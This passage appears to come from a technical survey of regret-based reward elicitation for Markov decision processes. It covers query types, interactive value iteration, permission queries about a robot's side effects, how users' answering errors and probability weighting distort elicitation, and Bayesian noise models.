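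On MDPs with 128 states and three reward dimensions, their method was about as accurate as interactive value iteration and needed 16 questions on average instead of 42. But it took about four hours of computing to serve all 50 users, while interactive value iteration took six minutes. Building the list in advance took 52 minutes of the four hours. The search took the rest, which was nearly four minutes per user, or about 14 seconds per question. Interactive value iteration took seven seconds for a whole session.

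### Preparing a few policies in advance

Lutz and colleagues study a different use for a short list. In one of their examples, a rescue team can train for only a few plans before a disaster. After an on-site assessment shows which routes are blocked, the team picks the most suitable plan. The problem is to choose k policies so that the best of them loses as little as possible, whichever MDP turns out to be the true one.

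In this setting, the planner has a finite list of possible MDPs, which can differ in their transitions as well as their rewards. It learns which MDP is the true one before the chosen policy starts, and nobody has to answer questions to identify it. In elicitation, by contrast, providing each piece of information takes the user some effort, and the software may have to act while much of the reward function is still unknown.

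If the MDPs differ only in their rewards, however, the loss that Lutz and colleagues minimise is exactly ε, the largest gap between the best policy and the best one on the list. The region vertex algorithm reduces ε by adding one policy at a time, while their algorithm, KAPS, looks for the best possible set of k policies. KAPS searches through ways of dividing the MDPs into k groups and finds the deterministic policy with the smallest max regret for each group. It can discard a grouping early if two MDPs in the same group already force a larger regret than the best solution found so far.

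In all the benchmarks, the largest improvement came from adding a second policy. This removed all regret in a power management problem and in a small grid world called Frozen Lake. The result is encouraging for short lists, but these benchmarks had at most 18 possible MDPs, while a box of 12 reward parameters, as in the COACH experiment, has 4,096 corners.

Engelen and colleagues also prepare small sets of policies, but for MDPs with uncertain transitions, and the system chooses among the policies by observing what happens as it runs. In their example of a machine part with an unknown amount of slip, one calibration has a max regret of 1/4, three reduce it to 1/16 and five to 1/64. Such figures are much harder to guarantee in general. The region vertex algorithm's check would not be valid with uncertain transitions, because the largest gap may not be at a corner. Engelen and colleagues prove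 that checking the regret of a given set of policies is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers, even if the uncertainties are independent.

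## What else can the user be asked?

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* notes that users may answer a bound query with a state's long-term value in mind instead of its immediate reward. The two-state handwashing model shows how much harm this can do.

In that model, a prompt has a reward of −c, a finished minute has a reward of 1, and always prompting is the better policy only if c is below 1. Suppose c is 2, so the device should wait. The long-term values under the best policy are then 1.5 for a prompt, 2.5 for a wait and 5 for the finished state. If the caregiver gives these figures as rewards, the reward for a finished minute is five times too high, and the difference between waiting and prompting shrinks from 2 to 1. Always prompting then appears to be worth about 20.6 and always waiting about 18.8, so the planner chooses prompting. Under the true rewards,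 that policy is worth 1.25, half as much as waiting. The same mistake happens for any c between 1 and 3.5. Minimax regret doesn't prevent it, because the caregiver's answers have removed the true reward function from R.

### Comparing larger pieces of behaviour

One remedy is to ask about pieces of behaviour large enough for the user to consider their consequences. Kevin Regan's research proposal, also called *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, considers questions about trajectories (particular sequences of states and actions), visitation frequencies and whole policies. Nobody could reasonably assign a numerical value to any of these, but people may be able to say which of two they prefer.

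| Question | Example | What the user must judge | Constraint after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound query | Is the reward for a prompt at least −1? | One reward in isolation | r(s,a) ≥ b |
| Trajectory comparison | Prompt now and finish a minute sooner, or wait? | Two particular courses of events | Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t,a_t) ≥ Σ_t γ^t · r(s′_t,a′_t) |
| Comparison of event counts | 1.25 prompts and 3.75 finished minutes, or no prompts and 2.5 finished minutes? | A trade-off between quantities | f·r ≥ g·r |
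| Policy comparison | Always prompt, or always wait? | What each rule leads to, and how good that is | f·r ≥ g·r |

All four constraints are linear in r, so each answer adds an inequality to those that define R. The minimax regret algorithms still work, although R is no longer a box.

In a trajectory comparison, the user imagines two stories that involve no probabilities. In the table's example, the device either prompts now and the person has finished a minute later, or it waits and the person finishes a minute after that. If the user prefers the prompt, c is at most 0.8, the discounted value of the minute saved. If the user would refuse a prompt that saved two minutes, c is at least 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. Either answer is enough to determine which policy is better. Both stories should end in the same state. If one ends with clean hands and the other with the person still stalled, the user will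 probably count what happens next, which causes the same confusion as before.

Any answer to the question about event counts settles the matter. Always prompting adds 1.25 prompts and 1.25 finished minutes, so the user prefers it exactly when c is below 1. However, these counts are discounted. If the session has a 20% chance of ending after each minute, they are the average numbers of prompts and finished minutes before it ends. Otherwise, the user has to understand why a prompt in ten minutes counts for less than one now.

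A policy comparison gives the same constraint, but the user has to work out the frequencies. Suppose a caregiver with c = 0.7 believes that a prompt succeeds half the time, when the true figure is three-quarters. Always prompting would then seem worthwhile only if c were below 0.5, so the caregiver says no. The software records that c is at least 1, which is false. The caregiver understood the question and has clear preferences, but the answer also depended on a mistaken belief about prompts. Regan suggests that trajectories may be easier to reason about than policies. They also leave less room for this kind of error, because they specify what happens.

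A comparison can also reduce minimax regret more than a bound query does. In the delivery problem, the current policy tosses a coin to choose between A and B, and the witness policy always delivers A. Asking which policy is better amounts to asking whether A is better than B. Either answer reduces minimax regret to zero, whereas the bound query about A left it at 6/7. The user also doesn't have to think about a number or a lottery.

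### Rewards that are sums of parts

Comparisons of event counts become unwieldy when there are thousands of different events. They become much shorter if the reward is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate rewards for the attributes of a state and action:

r(x) = r_1(x_1) + r_2(x_2) + … + r_n(x_n)

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes a version of COACH whose rewards take this form, with one term each for reaching the goal, making progress, the delay so far and the prompt. At most 15 numbers determine the rewards of all 4,410 state-action pairs. A policy's value then depends only on how often each kind of prompt, delay and so on occurs, not on how often particular combinations occur.

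This requires additive independence, a strong assumption that the user is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each value of each attribute is as likely in one as in the other. Suppose one coin toss decides between a quick step without a prompt and a slow step with an intrusive prompt. Another decides between a slow step without a prompt and a quick step with an intrusive one. Both lotteries give a 50% chance of a slow step and a 50% chance of an intrusive prompt. A caregiver who finds an intrusive prompt humiliating when the person is doing fine, but helpful after a long delay, will prefer the first lottery. A sum of separate rewards for prompts and delays cannot represent this preference.

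If the assumption holds, the software can ask about one attribute at a time. Boutilier's *CSC2534 Lecture3* (2014) gives an example with cars that differ in colour, body type and power. Each attribute has its own scale, from 0 for its worst value to 1 for its best, and a weight for how much that scale matters. Red and two doors each score 1, and 280 horsepower scores 0.7. With weights of 0.2 for colour, 0.3 for body type and 0.5 for power, a car with all three features has a utility of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85. Six numbers are enough to determine the utilities of all 36 possible cars.

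Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, set out what such questions mean. Local questions concern a single attribute, with everything else equal. The user might compare blue with grey, or choose between blue for certain and a lottery that gives red with probability p and grey otherwise. If the user prefers the certain blue, then

r_i(blue) ≥ p · r_i(red) + (1 − p) · r_i(grey)

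which is again linear in the rewards. The answer shows where blue lies between grey and red, but not whether colour matters more than power.

The software has to settle that by asking about whole cars. It takes a reference car, say the worst one in every respect, and creates variants that each have one attribute improved to its best value. It can then ask whether the user would rather have the reference car in red or with 350 horsepower, which compares the two weights directly. It can also ask the user to compare one of these variants with a lottery between the best and worst cars overall. Few such questions are needed, because each attribute requires the utilities of at most two whole cars. That helps because, as Braziunas and Boutilier point out, people find it difficult to compare outcomes with more than five or six attributes.

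In an MDP, "everything else equal" has to include the future. One could ask the caregiver to choose between a mild prompt and no prompt, given that the person finishes at the same moment either way. The answer then depends only on how unpleasant the prompt is. This works less well for valuing progress, because it is hard to say how good it is to have picked up the soap if doing so makes no difference to the washing.

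Where attributes do interact, a more general model groups them, for example with one term for prompt and delay and another for delay and progress. But the individual terms have no fixed meaning, because adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second whenever the delay is long leaves the total reward unchanged. Braziunas and Boutilier address this by holding the neighbouring attributes at their reference values whenever the software asks about a group. Regan's proposal instead keeps the simple sum over attributes and adds a bonus for a particular combination of them. Both the rewards and the combination that earns the bonus would then be uncertain.

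In 2011, Regan and Boutilier developed exact and approximate minimax regret algorithms for MDPs with additive rewards. The independence assumption is plausible in one of their two test domains, autonomic computing, because one server's clients don't care how well another server is doing. But Regan acknowledges in the proposal that this domain has no human user, so it can't show whether people find the questions easy. The other domain, assistive technology, needs a human expert's judgement, but prompts and delays may well interact there, which would violate the assumption.

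### Comparing bundles of rewards

In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013), the software starts with only the order of the rewards, from worst to best, which is even less information than bounds. When it can't determine which sequence of rewards is better, a human tutor compares them.

Ordinary value iteration finds the best action for one remaining step, then for two, and so on, until the values hardly change. Each sweep through the states uses the values from the sweep before. Without numerical rewards, the interactive version keeps a bundle for each state instead, which lists the expected discounted number of times each reward occurs. To choose between two actions, it has to decide which bundle is better. It tries these tests in order:

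1. If one bundle has at least as many rewards of every rank or better as the other, it is at least as good, whatever the numbers are.
2. Otherwise, a linear program checks whether the tutor's earlier answers imply that one bundle is better.
3. If they don't, the software asks the tutor, and the answer becomes a new linear constraint.

In the handwashing model, the ranking from worst to best is a prompt, a minute of waiting and a finished minute. With one step left, the ranking alone shows that waiting is better. With two steps left, prompting first gives 1 prompt, 0.2 waits and 0.6 finished minutes, while waiting first gives 1.6 waits and 0.2 finished minutes. The ranking doesn't determine which is better, so the software asks the tutor. If c is 0.5, the tutor prefers waiting, so the software can infer that c is at least 0.4. With three steps left, the software asks again, and the tutor prefers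 prompting, which implies that c is at most 0.64. After that, the answers settle every later comparison, and the device always prompts.

The method found the right policy with two questions, but the first was unnecessary because it was about what to do with two minutes left, and the device has no such deadline. One comparison of event counts between the two policies would have been enough.

Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem. A rough count shows why this is plausible. With 300 states and five actions, each sweep needs at most 1,200 comparisons. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the values settle to within 0.001 after about 135 sweeps, for a total of at most about 160,000 comparisons. Such a bound is a poor forecast of the actual number, however. In the experiments of *Reducing the Number of Queries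 in Interactive Value Iteration*, the original algorithm asked only about 120 questions on random MDPs of this size, because it could infer the other comparisons from the ranking or from earlier answers.

The same paper reduced the number of questions further in three ways. The improved algorithm calculates the bundles for all the actions before asking questions. If the third action is better than both of the others, the user doesn't need to compare those two. The algorithm also asks the most informative questions first. The best rule for this drew 5,000 reward functions consistent with the answers so far and chose the comparison on which they were most evenly divided. Finally, the algorithm tolerates small mistakes in the early sweeps, which later sweeps can correct. This is meant to avoid questions like the wasted one about two remaining minutes.

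| Version | Questions for allocating servers | Questions for COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 189 | 170 |
| Questions delayed | 109 | 115 |
| Most informative questions first | 87 | 78 |
| Small early mistakes allowed | 66 | 71 |

Each row adds a change to the version above it, and the figures are averages over 20 runs. On the random MDPs, the number of different rewards affected the number of questions much more than the number of states did. Delaying the questions over three sweeps reduced the average number of questions to about 25 for 50 states and ten rewards, but the lists of bundles that the software has to keep can easily grow very large.

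Regan and Boutilier needed about 200 bound queries on a problem the same size as the server problem. The 66 comparisons can't be measured directly against those 200 queries, because interactive value iteration is given the complete ranking of the rewards without having to ask for it. Ranking just ten rewards takes at least 22 pairwise comparisons in the worst case.

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes answering comparisons as much less demanding than specifying the reward function. This is true of its own example, which asks whether one r_1 and one r_3 are as good as two r_2. It is less convincing when each bundle contains fractional amounts of ten different rewards, and no people took part in the experiments. The algorithm also runs until its values converge, and it does not show a tutor who wants to stop early how much the current policy might lose.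 The software could provide this information by computing minimax regret over the feasible reward set that the answers define.

### Asking for permission

Some preferences are easier to express as permissions than as rewards. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The robot knows its reward function and the transition probabilities, but not whether it may dirty the carpet, move a box or open a door on the way.

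The agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it may not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. It treats the unknown features as forbidden until the user says otherwise. A linear program over visitation frequencies finds the best safe policy, with the frequency set to zero for every state in which a forbidden or unknown feature has changed. The user's answer therefore changes which policies are allowed without changing the rewards.

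The example below uses the routes from the paper, with invented times and an added detour that needs no permission.

| Route | Permission needed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 5 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1 and inner door | 8 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2 and inner door | 9 |
| Around the boxes | Inner door | 10 |
| Detour | None | 20 |

The building also has a third box and an outer door, but the robot's best route would not disturb either, whatever the user allowed, so there is no point in asking about them. To find the features worth asking about, the software first plans as if the user allowed everything, which gives the carpet route. It then forbids the carpet and plans again, and keeps replanning with different combinations of the features it has found forbidden until no new ones appear. The resulting policies play the same role as nondominated policies do when the rewards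 are unknown.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot can interrupt the user only once, to ask about k features. They choose this set of features, Q, by minimax regret. Let C be the features that the user would in fact allow the robot to change, and u(Q,C) the value of the best safe policy once the user has answered. The max regret of Q is

MR(Q) = max_{C,Q′} [u(Q′,C) − u(Q,C)]

where Q′ is any other set of k features. Regret here compares questions with one another, rather than policies.

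With k = 2, asking about the inner door and box 1 has a max regret of 15 minutes. If the user would allow only the carpet, the robot takes the 20-minute detour instead of the five-minute route it could have taken after asking about the carpet. Asking about the carpet and the inner door has a max regret of only 2 minutes, and no other pair has a lower one. In the worst case, the user would allow the inner door and box 1 but not the carpet, so the robot walks around the boxes in ten minutes instead of going past box 1 in eight.

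The software can rule out many sets without evaluating them. Once it has found that the carpet route is the worst case for the inner door and box 1, it can discard every other pair without the carpet, because each would lose at least 15 minutes in the same case. It also ignores features that never appear in a worst case for the sets it is considering.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, other squares had random penalties, and one carpet-free path was always available. The algorithm always found a question with the smallest max regret, and as k increased, it took much less time than checking every set of relevant features. A greedy method, which builds the set by adding the features of one worst-case policy at a time, did nearly as well for small k but worse for larger k. When k was close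 to ten, all the methods did well because the robot could ask about almost every carpet. The advantage was largest with four questions and ten relevant carpets.

An algorithm that minimises max regret should do best when measured by max regret, so comparing average regret is more informative. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave each carpet the same probability of being allowed. Their method again did better than the greedy one, except when this probability was close to 0 or 1.

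Asking for permission avoids the confusion between reward and long-term value, and the user doesn't have to weigh one thing against another. But the user also can't express trade-offs, such as accepting a dirty carpet to save an hour but not to save a minute. The method can handle some conditions, such as permission to open a door if the robot closes it again, but each one increases the number of possible questions and the number of policies the software has to consider.

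### When no safe route is known

The 2018 method needs the detour because, without a safe policy to fall back on, some answers would leave the robot with no policy, and u(Q,C) would be undefined. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) handles this case by changing the goal to finding a safe policy, or proving that none exists, with as few questions as possible. The robot asks about one feature at a time. The average number of questions depends on how likely the user is to allow each feature, so the method needs those probabilities and is no longer free of priors.

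Suppose both routes to the switch go through the same door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The user allows the door with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both routes and ends the search. Picking the route most likely to be safe and starting with the feature the user is most likely to allow, which is the carpet or the box, takes 2.24.

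The reason is that the robot can finish in two ways. It can prove that no safe policy exists by finding a forbidden feature on every route, or it can find a safe policy by finding an allowed feature in every blocking set. A blocking set is a set of features that would block every route if all of them were forbidden, but not if any one of them were allowed. In the example, the blocking sets are the door alone, and the carpet with the box. Zhang and colleagues score each question by the expected share of routes that a no would block, plus the expected share of blocking sets that a yes would rule out. The door scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75, while the carpet and the box each score 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.5.

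This score can still lead to a poor first question. If the user allows the door with probability 0.9 but the carpet and the box with probability only 0.1 each, the score again selects the door, although the quickest way to finish is usually to learn that the carpet and the box are both forbidden. Starting with the door takes 2.71 questions on average, compared with 2.09 for starting with the carpet or the box. A second rule avoids this problem by also calculating the probability that a safe policy exists.

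On grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed almost as few questions as the best possible plan, and the second rule did slightly better than the first. With 14 carpets, computing the best plan took about 41 seconds per question, and the rules were much faster. On a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, the second rule also came closest to matching a program that already knew all the user's answers. Once the robot has found a safe route, it can use the 2018 method to ask about a faster one.

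## What happens when the user answers wrongly?

All the methods so far treat the user's answer as a fact. If the user says that delivery A is worth at least 5, the software discards every reward function in which A is worth less, and no later answer can bring those functions back. If the user was wrong, the true reward function is among them, and the guarantee no longer holds for this user.

One wrong answer can lead to a larger loss than asking no questions. As before, A is worth between 0 and 10 and B between 4 and 6. Suppose the true values are 2 and 5, so the robot should deliver B. The software asks whether A is worth at least 5, and the user mistakenly says yes. It then asks whether A is worth at least 7.5, and the user correctly says no. With A's range now 5 to 7.5, the robot delivers A with probability 7/9, and the software reports an average loss of at most 0.78. The actual average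 loss is 7/9 × 3, or 2.33. The coin toss that the robot would have used before any questions loses only 1.5 on average.

More questions about A won't correct the error. Each one is about a value above 5, and a user who answers correctly will keep saying no, so the interval shrinks towards 5 but can't extend below it. The software can't detect the mistake either, because a new answer to a bound query can never contradict an old one. To detect it, the software would have to ask a question that earlier answers had already settled.

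There is a limit to how much harm one mistake can do. Suppose R is a box, the true reward for one state-action pair is η outside its interval, and all the other rewards are inside theirs. If f has a max regret of δ over R, then under the true rewards r, for any policy g,

r·g − r·f ≤ δ + η·|g(s,a) − f(s,a)| ≤ δ + η/(1 − γ)

This is because moving the one reward by η, to the edge of its interval, gives a reward function in R, under which f loses at most δ. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error of 0.01 adds at most 0.2 to the loss, but an error of 0.5 could add 10.

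### Why standard gambles can mislead

Some mistakes are slips. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, point out that many people, even after training, give inconsistent answers when asked to choose between a certain outcome and a lottery. Answers are least reliable near the indifference point, where the user likes both options about equally. Repeatedly halving an interval moves the questions towards this point, so later answers are more likely to be wrong, although each error is smaller.

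Bias is more worrying, because it pushes many answers in the same direction. A standard gamble reveals a reward only if the user judges lotteries by their expected utility, and there is good evidence that people often don't. Hines's 2011 doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. When they offered people $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, 80% of them took the certain $3,000. When they offered a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, 65% chose the $4,000 gamble. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so nobody who maximises expected utility would switch from the $3,000 option to the $4,000 one.

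Cumulative prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, accounts for this switch by probability weighting. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The theory also covers loss aversion and the effects of how someone describes a choice, but the weighting alone is enough to spoil a standard gamble. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the user values a chance p of the best outcome at w(p) instead of p. One common formula for the weight is

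w(p) = p^θ / (p^θ + (1 − p)^θ)^(1/θ)

where θ = 1 means no distortion. Experiments put θ at about 0.71 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

If every outcome counts as a gain over the smashed parcel, this formula predicts both answers in the delivery example. On the scale from the smashed parcel (−20) to the gift (10), A's true reward of 2 corresponds to a utility of 0.73. The question about 5 offers a 5/6 chance of the gift, which a user with θ = 0.71 values at 0.71. The user therefore prefers A for certain. This is a real preference, but the software wrongly records that A is worth at least 5. The question about 7.5 offers an 11/12 chance, which the user values at 0.81, so the user prefers the lottery.

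Hines takes the more common view that the robot should decide by expected utility, even though expected utility describes people's answers badly. One could argue instead that the robot should weight probabilities as people do.

To measure the harm the distortion can do, Hines considered a choice between two gambles. One gives the best outcome with probability p and outcome x₁ otherwise, while the other gives outcome x₂ with probability p′ and the worst outcome otherwise. The software has asked standard gamble questions until the utilities of x₁ and x₂ appear to be known exactly, so it reports a minimax regret of zero. Hines tried nine values for each probability and searched for utilities and values of θ that would make the software pick the wrong gamble. Such cases existed for 44% of the probability pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest loss was 0.215 with θ within one standard deviation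 of its average, and 0.444 within three.

The 44% understates the problem. It represents 36 of the 81 pairs, and these are exactly the pairs in which p′ is larger than p. In the other 45, the first gamble is at least as good whatever the utilities are, so no distortion could lead to a bad choice. Some user could therefore be misled in every pair where the better gamble depends on the utilities. But the search looked for the worst users, so it doesn't show how often real users would lose this much.

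### Cancelling the distortion

Hines's gamble equivalence method arranges the questions so that the weights cancel, which avoids having to measure each user's w and correct for it. Hines argues against relying on a formula for w because the usual ones fit individual people poorly. A weighting measured in one setting also may not carry over to another, since people distort probabilities more in medical choices than in choices about money. The method assumes that outcomes lie on a continuous scale with no upper limit, such as money, and that more is always better. The worst and best outcomes in the problem again have utilities 0 and 1.

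1. Find an amount z with utility 2. The user first adjusts a probability until two lotteries are equally good: a large prize or else the worst outcome, and a smaller prize or else the best outcome. The better prize then exactly makes up for the step from best to worst. Keeping the prizes and the probability fixed, the user names the z that makes "large prize or else the best outcome" as good as "smaller prize or else z". The same difference in prizes now makes up for the step from the best outcome to z, so the two steps are equal.
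2. Find a probability p* such that the user likes a p* chance of z as much as a 1 − p* chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. Since z has twice the utility, w(p*) must be half of w(1 − p*). Yes-or-no questions can narrow down p*.
3. Choose two amounts s and t whose utilities are known. The user names a third amount v, such that a p* chance of t is as good as a 1 − p* chance of v, with s otherwise in both cases. The utility of v is then halfway between those of s and t.

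Repeating the third step gives another amount with a known utility each time. These amounts put bounds on the utilities of the outcomes between them, and the software can calculate minimax regret as usual. p* is 1/3 for a user who doesn't distort probabilities and about 0.27 for a user with θ = 0.71. Under the two most common weighting formulas, a p* of exactly 1/3 means the user doesn't distort probabilities, so the software can go back to ordinary standard gambles.

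Hines tested the method on simulated users. Ten yes-or-no questions located p* accurately enough in nearly all cases. This held even with randomly drawn weighting functions, though a few of those would have needed two or three more questions. With 50 outcomes and 25 decisions, the current-solution strategy then took 13.5 questions on average to reduce minimax regret to 0.01, compared with 18.2 for halve-largest-gap. A strategy based on a guess about the shape of the utility function took only 10.3, but when the utilities were random, it did not finish within 100 questions for any user.

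About 25 questions in total is reasonable, but naming an amount takes more effort than answering yes or no. The method also removes only the bias, so if the user makes a mistake while the software is looking for p*, every later result will be wrong. It is also hard to apply to most MDPs, because they have no unlimited scale on which to place things like a spoken prompt or a half-finished handwash. For these MDPs, asking the user to compare two specific sequences of events seems better, because the question contains no probabilities for the user to distort.

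### Leaving room for error

Other remedies change what the software infers from an answer. The table applies three of them to the delivery example, where B is really better than A by 3.

| How the software reads the answers | Probability of delivering A | Loss it reports | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are exact | 7/9 | At most 0.78 | 2.33 |
| Each may be off by up to 3 | 3/5 | At most 2.4 | 1.8 |
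| "I'm not sure" about 5 means within 1 of it | 1/2 | At most 1 | 1.5 |
| Each has a 3% chance of being wrong | 1 | 0.17 on average | 3 |

With a margin of error ε, a yes means r(s,a) ≥ b − ε and a no means r(s,a) ≤ b + ε. The worst-case guarantee still holds as long as no answer is off by more than ε. In the example, a margin of 3 is just wide enough. But a slightly different user with the same θ might say that A is worth at least 5 when it is worth only 1.4, so a careful designer would choose a margin of at least 3.6.

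The drawback is that the answers give the software much less information. Here, two answers reduce minimax regret from 3 to 2.4, whereas exact answers would have reduced it to 0.78. Unless the user's answers contradict each other, an interval also never gets narrower than 2ε, so max regret may stop falling before it reaches an acceptable level, however many more questions the software asks.

Someone also has to choose the margin. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) models errors as random shocks to the user's utility, and found that worst-case regret became only mildly worse when the assumed size of the shocks was wrong. This is reassuring about random slips, but a bias that pushes every answer the same way is a different kind of error. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) tested a method of this kind with people recruited through an online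 marketplace for small paid tasks, who compared policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. The method's definition of the feasible set includes a threshold, Γ, for how inconsistent a person's answers may be.

The "I'm not sure" reply can be the most dangerous answer, even though it looks the most cautious. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* takes it to mean that the reward is within a small ε of b, which narrows the interval far more than a yes or a no would. This works for a user who has thought about the lottery and finds the two options equally good, but not for one who is unsure because the question is confusing. In the table, reading the reply as "between 4 and 6" excludes the true value of 2, and the robot loses more than the reported limit. It is safe to leave R unchanged and ask something else, which uses up a question but keeps the guarantee. Neither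 reading helps with the biased user, who was sure that A was better than the lottery.

### Treating answers as evidence

The method in the last row of the table replaces the feasible set with a probability distribution over reward functions. Chajewska and colleagues took this approach for one-shot and short sequential decisions, estimating the prior from other people's utilities. They evaluated it on prenatal testing decisions, using the utilities of 51 pregnant women. At each step, the software asks the question that most improves the expected quality of the decision, and stops once the expected loss is small enough.

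But their method has no model of wrong answers. A yes still sets the probability of everything below b to zero, so a mistake is as permanent as before. The user is protected by the questions being few and fairly easy. With the looser of two stopping thresholds and answers taken from the women's recorded utilities, elicitation took between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. The questions were typically about 0.2 away from the indifference point on a scale from 0 to 1. The average loss was at most 0.04, but the largest was 0.28, even though every answer was correct.

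Boutilier added a model of wrong answers in 2002, in the POMDP formulation of elicitation. Each type of question has a fixed probability of a mistaken yes and of a mistaken no, both 3% in the experiments. An answer then makes some utility functions less likely without ruling any out. Suppose that all values in the initial ranges for A and B are equally likely. After the yes to 5 and the no to 7.5, there is still a 6% chance that A is worth less than 5. A's expected reward is about 6.1 and B's is 5, so the robot always delivers A. The true loss is 3, the worst in the table.

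Unlike the feasible set, the distribution can recover from a wrong answer. If the software asks about 5 again and the user now says no, the chance that A is worth less than 5 rises to 66%. A's expected reward falls to 3.8, and the robot correctly switches to B.

Repeating the question works only if the first answer was a slip. A user who distorts probabilities will say yes again. Because the model treats the second answer as independent evidence, the estimated chance that A is worth less than 5 then falls to 0.2%, which reinforces the mistake. The model of the answers has to include the bias to correct it.

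A fixed error rate is also unrealistic, since people rarely make mistakes when one option is far better. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) also considers a logistic model, in which errors become less likely as the difference in utility grows. It studies questions that ask the user to pick a favourite from a set. Its main result is that the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about, if the software looks only one question ahead. In the delivery problem, for example, offering A and B lets the user take the better one, and the software learns from the choice which one that is.

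*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proves the same equivalence for minimax regret. The noise models belong to the Bayesian half of the paper, while the regret-based half still represents the user's preferences by hard constraints. The guarantees for noisy answers concern how informative a question is, not how much the user might lose.

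If every answer might be wrong, no finite number of answers rules out any reward function, so minimax regret over the possible reward functions stays at its initial value of 3. The software can still guarantee a small loss on average or with high probability, but only if the prior and the error rates are right. Allowing a margin of error keeps a true worst-case limit, provided the user's mistakes never exceed that margin.

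### Telling the user what to look at

It may be better to prevent mistakes than to allow for them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot arm that learns from a person's demonstrations how to carry things. Someone teaching it to carry coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but forget about its distance from a person nearby. The demonstrations then give misleading evidence about how much that distance matters. The robot follows up by showing the teacher two movements and asking which is better.

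Merker and colleagues change this process in two ways. First, they correct the prior. The robot keeps what it learned about features that the person demonstrated well, starts afresh on the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects, which a language model helps identify, have weights near zero. The most informative questions are then about the neglected features. Second, the robot tells the person what it is unsure about and asks them to focus on that when choosing.

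In simulations of two tasks, the corrected prior increased the reward of the robot's chosen movements by an average of 13.0% over standard preference learning after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and a person. The demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. These gains came from the prior alone, without explanations.

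In simulation, adding the explanations to the corrected prior made little difference when there were two neglected features. When there was one, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers showed how the person felt about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others.

The corrected prior and the explanations did better with people. Twelve participants answered questions about the coffee task in four conditions, with and without each change. After ten questions per task, both changes had significantly improved the robot's reward, and each worked better when combined with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, made their purpose clearer and reduced the reported workload. They did not significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and participants did not significantly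 prefer them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the highlighted feature, and another liked balancing the features without help.

This is a small study under favourable conditions. The researchers told participants what the robot should achieve, so they did not have to express their own preferences, and the robot always knew which feature the demonstrations had neglected. If the robot had directed attention to the wrong feature, its explanation could have done harm.

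Regret-based elicitation could use the same kind of explanation, but the software would have to change the constraint to match. Suppose one movement stays further from the person and the other stays further from the laptop. A user concentrating on the person picks the first, even if the second is better overall. With the usual constraint, f·r ≥ g·r, the software would treat this choice as a judgement about the whole movement and could rule out the true reward function. The constraint should include only the features the user was asked to consider, and it is valid only if the user ignored the rest.

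## Is a good policy enough, or must the reward itself be learned?

In the two-state handwashing model, always prompting is the best policy for any prompt cost c between 0.2 and 0.7, so a caregiver who gives that range has given enough information to choose a policy. But suppose the dementia progresses, and a prompt now works half the time instead of three-quarters. Always prompting is then worth 3.33 − 1.67c, while always waiting is still worth 2.5. Prompting is better only if c is below 0.5, and the caregiver's range doesn't show whether it is. Minimax regret has risen from zero to 0.2, although the caregiver's preferences haven't changed.

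If the device had learned c to within 0.05 at the start, it would probably know what to do now. It would also have spent the caregiver's time on questions that made no difference to the original policy. Regret-based elicitation avoids such questions, but many researchers building robots that question people have instead tried to reduce uncertainty about the reward function itself.

### Questions that narrow down the reward

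In this research, the user typically compares two movements of a robot or a car. The reward for a movement is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the software keeps a probability distribution over the weights.

Volume removal is one rule for choosing the next question. After an answer, the software multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer. The total is then below 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If the software expects the user to pick the first movement with probability p, the expected volume removed is

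1 − p² − (1 − p)²

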